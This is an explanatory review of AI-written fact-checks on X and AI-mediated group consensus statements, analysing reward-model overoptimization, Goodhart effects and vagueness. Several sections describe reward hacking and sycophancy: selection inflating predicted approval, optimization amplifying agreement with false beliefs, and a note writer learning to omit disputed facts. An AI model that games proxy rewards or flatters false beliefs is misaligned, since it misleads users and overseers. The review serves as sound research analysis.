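After X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025, Li and Bakker (2026) tested one on the live platform in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Li and Bakker prompted Grok-4-fast to gather evidence, including sources from across the political spectrum, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and write it. X's ClaimOpinion model, a small classifier trained on past ratings, then filtered out opinionated drafts before submission. Li and Bakker hadn't trained the writer on a bridging reward, so the test shows what prompting and a filter can do, but not whether RLCF works.

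X labels AI-written notes, so the raters could see who had written them. They still rated them higher on average. Li and Bakker estimated the difference separately for three groups of raters, on the scale from 0 to 1. Adding up their coefficients gives these advantages for the AI-written notes:

| Raters | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.012 |

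Li and Bakker emphasize that the AI-written notes did better across the political spectrum. The simple averages support this, but the advantage was close to zero among right-leaning raters. In their main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the advantage disappears at a rater factor of about +0.55 and becomes a disadvantage further to the right. On the left, it lasts until about −1.0. For a system meant to bridge the two sides, this is less encouraging than the overall result.

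The AI-written notes reached helpful status 13.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the human notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI writer, which could only see posts that enough users had already flagged. Its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI-written notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

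Raters were more likely to praise the AI-written notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased. They also more often said the note wasn't needed (36.6% of critical ratings, compared with 25.7%), often because the writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

### What X uses now

X has since built its own AI writer, called Community Writer. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), the Community Notes team reports that in June 2026 this tool wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status.

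The Community Writer uses the general model Grok 4.20 and a specialized version, CN Grok, that X trained further on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues say this training uses information about what people previously found helpful. That could mean RLCF or a simpler method, such as fine-tuning on successful notes.

The Community Writer uses predicted approval to select notes. It samples up to three drafts from each model, keeps the one ClaimOpinion rates best, and checks it with another model trained to predict whether a note will reach helpful status. After submission, it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

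X also sets a daily note limit for each AI writer based on its record, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, as a share of the total. A record of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This gives anyone who runs an AI writer a reason to optimize for approval, even if they never train a model on ratings.

Another feature, Collaborative Notes, resembles the Habermas Machine's critique round. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted notes and revised them after contributors rate and criticize them. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that revision raised the notes' scores, but only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. A likely reason is that Collaborative Notes had a median of only five raters,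 and most people who rated the first version didn't return to rate the second.

### Approval and accuracy

A group statement is supposed to express what its members think, so their approval is direct evidence that it succeeds. A fact-check makes claims about the world, which can be wrong no matter how many people on both sides approve of it. Community Notes has a reasonable record on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined on that subject to be entirely accurate. But raters can reward a note for its accuracy only if they recognise that it is accurate. In the field test, the share of critical ratings that called a note incorrect was about the same for AI-written notes (24.0%) as for human ones (22.6%).

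The opposite error is failing to show a correct note because one side rejects it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none received enough support to appear. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on a study from before the midterms, which found that Community Notes had failed to flag the vast majority of the false election claims studied.

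Rejection by one side is a good reason not to call a group statement common ground, but for a fact-check it may only show that the subject is partisan. An AI writer trained with the note intercept as its reward would get a low reward for a correct note in a case like Pratt's, and could learn to avoid such subjects or leave out the disputed fact.

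## What happens when predicted endorsement is optimized hard

All these systems use a predicted score in place of people's real approval, and the prediction is sometimes wrong. Picking the candidate statement with the highest score favors statements that the model has overrated. If the system chooses from enough candidates, or a developer trains the drafting model on the scores, predicted endorsement can keep rising after real endorsement has levelled off or started to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

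### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a participant would rate all 16 candidates 5 out of 7, and the reward model's errors are random with a typical size of one point. Some predictions will be near 4 and others near 6, and the highest will average about 6.8. The system picks the candidate with the highest prediction, which the participant rates 5 like the rest. This choice does no harm, because the participant likes all the candidates equally, but the winning score overstates the participant's approval by about 1.8 points on average.

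When the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the predicted score is the real score plus independent noise and both follow a bell curve. The share of a candidate's predicted lead that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\text{Var(real score)}}{\text{Var(real score)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

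If real endorsement varies as much across candidates as the prediction errors do, half of the top candidate's predicted lead is real. Adding candidates still raises real endorsement, but only half as fast as it raises predicted endorsement.

Noise of this kind can't make real endorsement fall, because that requires errors that get worse among unusual candidates. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and selection can then favor answers that are much too long.

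### Measuring the pressure

The standard measure of selection pressure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the texts a system returns with the texts its language model would normally write. For best-of-N selection it has a simple formula. Let *U* be the share of drafts that score no higher than a given draft. Keeping the best of *N* multiplies that draft's chance of being the output by *N U*^(*N*−1). Among the winners, ln *U* averages −1/*N*, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is

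$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The table gives this pressure for three values of *N*. It also shows how much selection overstates the winner when all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with typical size *s*.

| Candidates | Selection pressure | Overstatement, one person | Overstatement, mean of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03*s* | 0.46*s* |
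| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77*s* | 0.79*s* |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25*s* | 1.45*s* |

Going from 16 candidates to 1,024 takes 64 times as much work but doesn't quite double the overstatement. Best-of-N therefore optimizes fairly gently, at least while large errors stay this rare.

### Errors in a group's score

Averaging over participants cancels some of the error. If five predictions have independent errors of size *s*, their mean has an error of *s*/√5, or about 0.45*s*, which is why the values in the last column of the table are lower.

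A single underestimate can lower the predicted minimum much more than the predicted mean, because the minimum is just the lowest prediction. Suppose five people would all rate a statement 5, but the model predicts 3 for one of them. The predicted mean falls only to 4.6, but the predicted minimum falls to 3, so ranking by the minimum would probably reject a good statement because of one error.

The predicted minimum can also be too high. If one participant dislikes every candidate about equally and the other four are content, the predicted minimum is that one participant's predicted score, and picking the highest of 16 overstates it by 1.77*s*. Selecting by the mean would overstate each participant's endorsement by an average of 0.79*s*. Selecting by the minimum is meant to protect the least satisfied person, but here it exaggerates that person's approval more than twice as much as selecting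 by the mean would.

A ranked rule such as the Schulze method limits the damage from a single large error. If the model overrates a statement by 10 points for one participant, the statement still gains only that participant's vote in each comparison.

Neither averaging nor voting removes errors that all the predictions share. The same network makes every prediction, so if it is biased toward length or polish, it may overrate a long, polished statement for every participant. If half the variance of each error is shared, the error in the mean of five predictions is 0.77*s* instead of 0.45*s*, and the score of the best of 16 statements is overstated by 1.37*s*. With 1,000 participants, the independent parts almost cancel, but the overstatement is still 1.25*s*. A larger group therefore does little to correct a bias in the reward model.

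### What the scaling studies found

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimized against the small models and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

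$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score rises, peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 16 candidates, for example, selection would be no better than a random draft at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000.

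Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Bakker and colleagues had 10,434 overlapping pairs, about five times that many.

Later work explains this decline. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can get worse once *N* passes a critical value, and that no selection method can fully make up for an inaccurate reward model when the language model rarely writes good responses. For group statements, this means that errors in the reward model do more harm when the drafting model seldom produces an acceptable compromise. In one experiment, on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with *N* and then fell, while the predicted reward stayed high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives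 conditions that make such a decline inevitable and proposes a method, HedgeTune, for finding the best setting before it begins.

The 2022 study didn't find a clean rule for how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

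$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}$$

Past a certain point, more selection is useless without more data, and the benefit of more data grows slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, *M*, from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested how the rule depends on *M*, using up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidates per prompt. A √(ln *M*) curve fitted the results far better than one proportional to *M* or √*M*. For their smallest reward model, though, the results didn't show whether √(ln *M*) or ln *M* fitted better.

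For the 10,434 pairs in the 2022 DeepMind system, ln *M* is 9.3, far above the 1.84 of best-of-16. That would be enough data for much more selection if every comparison were relevant to a new prompt. In the full theory, only relevant comparisons count, and they could be a small share when every group brings a new question and new opinions.

Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used an AI model in place of people, and the 2026 paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work. DeepMind's experiments provide some evidence from people, but only at one level of selection. Groups endorsed the statement selected from 16 candidates more than a single unselected one, so selecting from 16 hadn't done more harm than good, but 8 or 64 candidates might have worked better. In the Supernotes test, real raters scored the selected notes lower than the model had predicted, perhaps partly because selection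 favored notes whose scores the model overstated.

### Reranking or training

A developer can use the scores to choose among finished drafts, which is called reranking, or to train the drafting model itself. Bakker and colleagues chose reranking because it let them change the welfare function without retraining and had matched or beaten reinforcement learning in other recent work. Reranking takes extra time on every question, and their participants waited between 20 seconds and two minutes for statements.

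The reward model still somewhat influenced the drafting model, because it helped choose the statements for the second round of training. Bakker and colleagues compare the process to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly trains a model on its own best outputs. The optimization pressure was mild because there were two rounds, with human ratings in between.

Full reinforcement learning can optimize the predicted score much further than best-of-n sampling, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, to achieve the same improvement. When they compared the two methods at equal predicted scores, the results were more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in real score. Reinforcement learning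 therefore isn't worse in principle, but it can more easily go past the peak.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls in a similar way when developers train a language model directly on preferences. A correction for length didn't fix this and may have made it worse.

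Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also need different things from a reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate ranking is enough for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ enough between likely outputs, or training becomes very slow. In their experiments, training was slower with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the language model's outputs correctly.

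A group objective could make this worse. On a question that splits four people evenly, a statement for one side might score 6, 6, 1 and 1, and a statement for the other side might score 1, 1, 6 and 6. Both average 3.5. Each participant's scores vary a lot, but the group reward hardly does, so a drafting model trained on the mean might learn the least from the most divisive questions. Razin and colleagues didn't study group rewards, so this is only a prediction from their theory.

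### How optimization amplifies agreement

Some features become more common under selection even when the reward model predicts people's preferences correctly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one of them, the tendency of chatbots to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. If *g* is 1 for drafts with some feature and 0 for the rest, best-of-N changes the feature's frequency by

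$$N \,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\ U^{N-1}\right)$$

where *U* is again a draft's position in the ranking. As *N* grows, *U*^(*N*−1) becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring drafts, so what matters is how common the feature is among those.

Suppose 20% of all drafts repeat a participant's false claim, but 50% of those in the top-scoring tenth do. If the highest-scoring of 16 drafts is selected, it comes from that top tenth 81% of the time. Assuming the share of drafts that repeat the claim is constant within the top tenth and within the rest, the selected draft repeats it about 44% of the time. With four drafts the figure is 28%, and with 1,024 it is practically 50%.

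For training, Shapira and colleagues obtain a similar formula with *e*^(β*r*) in place of the ranking term, where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. Mild optimization increases agreement with false beliefs if responses that agree with them have a higher average reward than responses that correct them. They attribute this difference to the people comparing responses, who may prefer to see a belief affirmed.

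Researchers tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-*N* selection made agreement more common on those prompts as *N* grew, and less common on the others.

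The reward model in a group-statement system is supposed to predict agreement, so favoring agreement isn't a mistake. It becomes a problem when opinions rest on false claims. If most of a group wrongly believes that road deaths are rising, a statement that repeats the claim may get high endorsement, both predicted and real. A better reward model would not fix this, and neither would averaging across participants, which dilutes a false belief that one participant holds but not one that most of the group shares.

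Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Group-statement systems always work this way, since participants rate statements about questions they have just given their opinions on.

One proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The right penalty provably stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but the researchers haven't tried it in training. A group-statement system would have to separate false factual claims from opinions, or the penalty would discourage the agreement the system is meant to find.

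### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust a candidate when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained sets of five on the same data with different random seeds. They rated each candidate by the lowest of its five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In simulations with up to 12,500 candidates, both methods prevented the decline under best-of-N, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. A plain average didn't prevent it when those labels were wrong.

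Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, after training reward models on real human preferences. Reward models with different pretraining were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their top choices among 16 candidates differed more than half the time. On a summarization task, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the unselected output 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Using several reward models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using several with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so it would be far more practical for the Habermas Machine's 1.4-billion-parameter reward model than for the 70-billion-parameter one from 2022.

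An ensemble of reward models can't detect errors that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly half. In the summarization task, outputs doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded both changes.

They also had to deal with the arbitrary constant in each model's Bradley-Terry scores, which makes the lowest of five models' scores meaningless. They added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This wouldn't make scores comparable between participants, because someone who loathes every candidate would get about the same average score as someone who likes them all.

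Another remedy is to penalize the language model for drifting from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this acted like stopping the training early. The penalty limited the damage but didn't improve the result at any given distance from the starting point, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization with a single reward model, and this reduced performance. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced performance.

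The simplest way to limit drift with best-of-*N* is to write fewer drafts. Huang and colleagues offer an alternative that stops favoring higher predicted scores above a level that someone has to choose. They prove that its performance doesn't decline as *N* grows, and their experiments support this.

Developers can also collect new ratings of the statements the system now produces and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with new ratings for each, would raise the final score by an amount proportional to ln *k*. The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, and the extra rounds wouldn't remove the overstatement that comes from random error. For Bakker and colleagues, a second round of data improved the reward model only slightly.

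A final human vote, like the Habermas Machine's, can correct some prediction errors, but not a flaw that all the options share. If the real group endorsement of four statements typically varies by *t*, picking the best one gains about 1.03*t* over a random pick, provided people rate consistently.

### Testing predictions against real endorsement

A reward model can rank most pairs of statements correctly and still overrate the one it scores highest, so Bakker and colleagues' accuracy test doesn't show how hard a system can optimize for the predictions before they become unreliable.

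A direct experiment would have the system write 1,024 candidate statements for each group and question. The system would select the one with the highest predicted score from the first 4, the first 16, the first 64, the first 256 and all 1,024, plus one at random. Participants would rate the selected statements on the seven-point scale without knowing how each was chosen. Predicted scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers would first use ratings of other random drafts to convert scores into expected ratings. They could then plot expected and actual endorsement against the number of candidates, with separate curves for the mean and the minimum and for questions that divide the group.

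The experiment could be small. If the difference between two statements' average ratings typically varies by one point from round to round, about 200 rounds would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 0.2 points. Fifty groups of five could complete them in one four-question session each. Paying all 250 people for an hour-long session at Bakker and colleagues' rate of £15 an hour would cost about £3,750, compared with roughly £46,000 for the original study. Testing both objectives would take longer sessions or more groups, since each would add its own statements to rate.

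## What kind of statement wins broad predicted approval

A system that rewards broad approval may favor statements with little substance. Konya and colleagues raised this concern after their 2024 project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They expect people on opposing sides to agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract" statements than on specific ones, which would bias any score based only on agreement.

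### What the peacebuilders agreed on

More than 100 people took part through the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, then a joint one. In each dialogue, participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast. GPT-4 then picked out the distinct ideas in the answers with the best bridging scores and rewrote each one, keeping to the participants' own wording. After reviewers from all sides approved the drafts, participants voted on them, and this final vote included no predicted votes.

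The joint dialogue produced five published demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. For each statement, the table shows the share of people in the least supportive group who agreed with it and where participants ranked it within its set of five.

| Statement | Lowest group agreement | Rank in its set |
|---|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | | |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
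| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| International fund towards a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| **To residents** | | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
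| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

The statement with the least agreement, on occupation and settlements, is one of the more specific ones. The call for a ceasefire and the release of hostages is also specific, yet at least 92% of each group agreed with it. Konya and colleagues published only the joint statements meant for outside audiences, so the table doesn't show whether more specific proposals failed earlier in the process.

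Agreement was also a poor guide to what mattered most to people. If the team had picked the one demand with the highest agreement in its least supportive group, it would have chosen including civil society in the talks, which is what the participants' own organizations do. But participants ranked the ceasefire far above the other demands. It scored 0.88 on a scale that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, while no other demand scored above 0.33.

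### Why specific commitments cost approval

Each specific commitment gives someone a reason to object. If each of five people has a 90% chance of accepting any given commitment, and all these decisions are independent, then all five will accept a statement with one commitment 59% of the time, but a statement with three only 21% of the time.

The separate dialogues show how dropping details can create agreement. The Israeli Jews envisioned two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation. The Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and the Palestinian citizens of Israel wanted recognition of the State of Palestine. Konya and colleagues grouped all three under "independence", noting that such labels capture only an abstract common thread.

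Commitments can also win support, so the pressure towards vagueness depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose five people would all rate a vague statement 5 out of 7, and adding a specific measure raises four of the ratings to 6 and lowers the fifth to 3. The mean rises from 5 to 5.4, the product rises from 3,125 to 3,888, and the specific version wins a vote by 4 to 1. The vague version scores higher under the egalitarian objective. It also scores higher if the rule counts how many people agree, because the count treats mild and strong agreement alike and the specific version loses one supporter. The peacebuilding project used this kind of count, taking the lowest share of agreement across groups.

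*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes a similar problem in panels of human experts, where seeking consensus can produce generalized statements without the caveats that make expert advice useful.

### Testing whether ambiguity helps

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, three of the peacebuilding researchers and a colleague later defined a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it implies in practice. A language model played 30 people with different backgrounds and judged, as each of them, whether each of 40 to 60 concrete proposals was consistent with the statement. If a share *x* of the judgments on a proposal are "yes", its disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The statement's ambiguity is the average score over all the proposals.

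Ambiguous statements did not reliably get more approval from the less supportive of the two opinion groups in any of four public consultations on Polis, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. The researchers had expected ambiguous statements to win broader support, but in the Austrian consultation on energy they tended to do slightly worse.

The team also scored winning statements from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly for ambiguity, using only discussions in which members had started on opposite sides. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or only slightly agreed, while the share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity therefore seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition.

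These results count against the idea that ambiguity reliably creates common ground, but they don't settle the original concern. The Habermas Machine data included only winning statements, so they can't show whether vagueness helped those statements beat more specific drafts. The ambiguity measure can also miss empty statements. If a statement is so bland that every rater finds it compatible with every proposal, the raters don't disagree and it scores zero.

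The raters were simulated, too. Their scores correlated at 0.48 with human scores on 20 university speech policies, and the researchers didn't check them against people on the Polis or Habermas Machine statements. One simulated rater for the British question about prisons was a homeowner in Michigan. The analysis also didn't control for statement length.

### Scoring concreteness as well

Konya and colleagues propose measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with its bridging score. *Agora* (2026), which describes a way to teach consensus-finding with AI personas, already scores the two separately. A language model rates each consensus statement from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including how concrete and testable it is, regardless of popular support. In the scoring guide, "the wage should be fair" is an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

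However, asking a language model to rate a statement's ambiguity may not be reliable enough. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, these direct ratings were only weakly related to human disagreement. For 20 statements designed to fool this method, the ratings were in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Wording can sound precise but leave the main question open. For example, people could disagree about whether a rule that new commercial buildings must have net-zero emissions lets developers buy carbon offsets. A system that rewarded apparent concreteness might select such statements.

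Judging statements against specific cases should work better, but it takes far more computation. With 30 raters, 60 cases and two phrasings of each question, scoring one statement takes 3,600 queries, and scoring 16 candidates takes 57,600. Predicting whether each member of a group of five would endorse each of the 16 candidates takes 80 predictions.

### Length and polish

The evidence on length is more direct. When Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, its statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, although the team had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings, but it doesn't explain the machine's whole advantage in endorsement.

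A preference for longer statements can be reasonable, since they have room for more people's reasons. It is a mistake if the reward model learns to score statements higher just for being longer, and the same error could then affect its predictions for everyone in the group.

The length of winning statements also complicates the argument about vagueness, because they should be short if every added commitment reduces support. But the extra words may mostly add reasons and qualifications, which can please people without committing the group to much more. For example, one of the machine's statements on prisons clearly supports reducing the number of prisoners, then adds that more prisons may be needed to relieve overcrowding, but not at the expense of rehabilitation.

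The reward model may also have learned to favor good writing. Tessler and colleagues trained it mainly on participants' rankings, but also to predict whether people had rated a statement's quality highly. Because one network learned both tasks, signs of good writing could influence its predictions of agreement. People's ratings of agreement and quality can also affect each other, though the 2022 exclusion test showed that the two aren't interchangeable.

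Some of the extra text didn't belong, and the researchers who studied ambiguity had to cut it from 29 of the statements they analyzed. The prison statement, for instance, ended with supposed comments from participants about how well they had worked together, although group members never communicated directly. It's unclear whether participants saw this passage.

### Between the members' opinions

To see whether group statements were compromises, Tessler and colleagues used Sentence-T5, a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each question, the team embedded a sentence that agreed with a position, such as raising taxes, and one that disagreed. The line between these two points is the position axis. If *a* and *d* are the embeddings of the agreeing and disagreeing sentences, the position of a text with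 embedding *x* can be written as

$$t = \frac{(x-d)\cdot(a-d)}{\lVert a-d\rVert^2}$$

A position is 0 at the disagreeing sentence and 1 at the agreeing one. In 96% of cases, the group statement fell between the lowest and highest of the five members' opinions. A sixth opinion drawn at random from the same population would fall in that range only about two thirds of the time, because each of the six would be equally likely to be the highest or the lowest.

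The measure is fairly noisy. The positions of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue, explaining 41% of the variation in those ratings. Noise also spreads the opinions out, which makes it easier for a group statement to fall between them. And a statement can count as within the range even if it is very close to one end.

A real compromise, a neutral description of both sides and an evasive statement could also all fall near the middle. The finding is good evidence that the machine rarely took a more extreme position than any member, but weaker evidence that it found a good compromise. Tessler and colleagues also used this axis to estimate how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions.

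### Proposals that no participant made

A single axis also can't represent a proposal that goes beyond the original question. In an example from Tessler and colleagues' supplement, a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The machine's winning statement acknowledged some possible benefits but mostly opposed the idea. It suggested that the government invest in voluntary ways to raise turnout, which no participant had proposed. By the end, four of the five participants agreed that the government shouldn't fine people for not voting.

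Turnout campaigns are a sensible compromise if supporters of compulsory voting mainly want higher turnout and opponents mainly dislike coercion. But the reward model has less information for predicting support for a new idea. Someone who thinks the campaigns waste public money has no reason to say so in an opinion about compulsory voting, and can object only in the critique round.

The 2022 speed-limit statement had also added a measure nobody asked for, more education. Both additions are mild, voluntary measures with few obvious opponents, which may have helped the statements win. Two examples are too few to tell whether this is a general pattern.

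The peacebuilding project gave GPT-4 little scope for such proposals, because it had to work from ideas participants had already expressed. Konya and colleagues suggest letting a language model propose new combinations in future, as long as participants vote on the results.

### A vague statement as a first step

Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as shared information that can inform later proposals, and they don't expect a group statement to settle an issue. A vague statement could therefore still be useful if it helps the group take the next step.

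The peacebuilding project offers some support for this. The separate dialogues identified broad shared values, such as peace and equality, and the team told participants about these values to build trust before the joint dialogue. That dialogue then produced more specific demands, including the ceasefire. But the project had no comparison group, so the joint dialogue might have gone equally well if participants hadn't been told about the shared values.

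The project also had a process for finding disagreements that the wording had hidden. One of the Israeli participants' red lines was justifying the October 7 attack. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this red line, some worried that it would rule out any explanation of why the attack happened. The reviewers agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

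Without a later step like this, vague wording may only postpone the argument. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* gives the example of Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, which failed by about one percentage point and whose question left doubt about what a "yes" would mean. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

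Some critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that even Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus.

### Principles too general to direct an AI system

Vagueness is a more immediate problem when a statement is meant to guide an AI system. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reviews the ten projects that OpenAI funded to involve the public in AI governance. Most tried to produce general principles, partly because developers can use a list of principles to train a model, a method known as constitutional AI. Moats and Ganguly argue that more universal values may be less useful for guiding action. For example, Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear how this should affect a chatbot's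 everyday answers.

Their argument rests on project reports and interviews with some of the teams, not on tests of AI systems trained on such principles. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* cites related 2026 work by Clifford and colleagues, who inferred written principles from people's preferences and found that different interpreters applying the same principles agreed only 73% of the time. The principles gave some guidance, but much still depended on who applied them.

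A statement doesn't always have to be general to win broad approval. The chatbot slate that Fish and colleagues produced through the same OpenAI program won strong approval with rules about data storage and user control, each with an example. These rules are specific enough for a developer to act on, though applying them would still take some judgment.

Another project, Case Law for AI, asked people to choose between a chatbot's possible responses to specific situations. In one case, a user wants to remove a guest who won't leave their apartment, and details such as the user's state or the length of the guest's stay can vary. Moats and Ganguly think developers could retrain a model entirely on such cases. Developers would need to generate enough sensible cases and would still have to decide what to do when participants disagree about the right response.

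## How minority views and dissent fare

A group statement can win high approval and still contain little of what the minority thinks. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the Habermas Machine's three main cohorts, where members disagreed about the issue at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds.

### How much weight minority opinions get

The team classed each participant as majority or minority by which side of neutral they chose when they first rated the issue. It then placed every opinion and group statement on the position axis described earlier, and found the mix of members' opinions that best reproduced each statement's position. The minority's weight is its share of that mix.

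Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critique round, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues think that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision then moves towards the minority. Participants generally preferred the revised statement, so the machine wasn't just switching from favouring one side to favouring the other.

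If the majority's opinions were all at 1 on the axis and the minority's all at 0, the initial statement would be at 0.71 and the revised one at 0.64. Even the revised statement would be 1.8 times as far from a minority member's opinion as from a majority member's. Weighting each group in proportion to its size, as a plain average of everyone's positions would, doesn't mean that the statement suits everyone equally well.

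These weights are also averages over many groups. If the machine gave the minority no weight in half the groups and a weight of 0.58 in the rest, the average would still be 0.29. The veto core is meant to rule out such unevenness by letting any large enough coalition block a statement.

The measure covers a statement's position but not its reasons. A statement can move towards the middle through softer wording, without explaining why anyone objects. As described earlier, outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine and human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. That comparison had no critique phase, so statements revised after critique might have done better.

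While the statements moved towards the minority, participants' own views more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The imbalance is larger than it looks, because about two and a half times as many people could have joined the minority as could have joined the majority. If each change involved one person switching sides, a minority member was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member. This is a rough estimate, since people who started neutral could also join either side.

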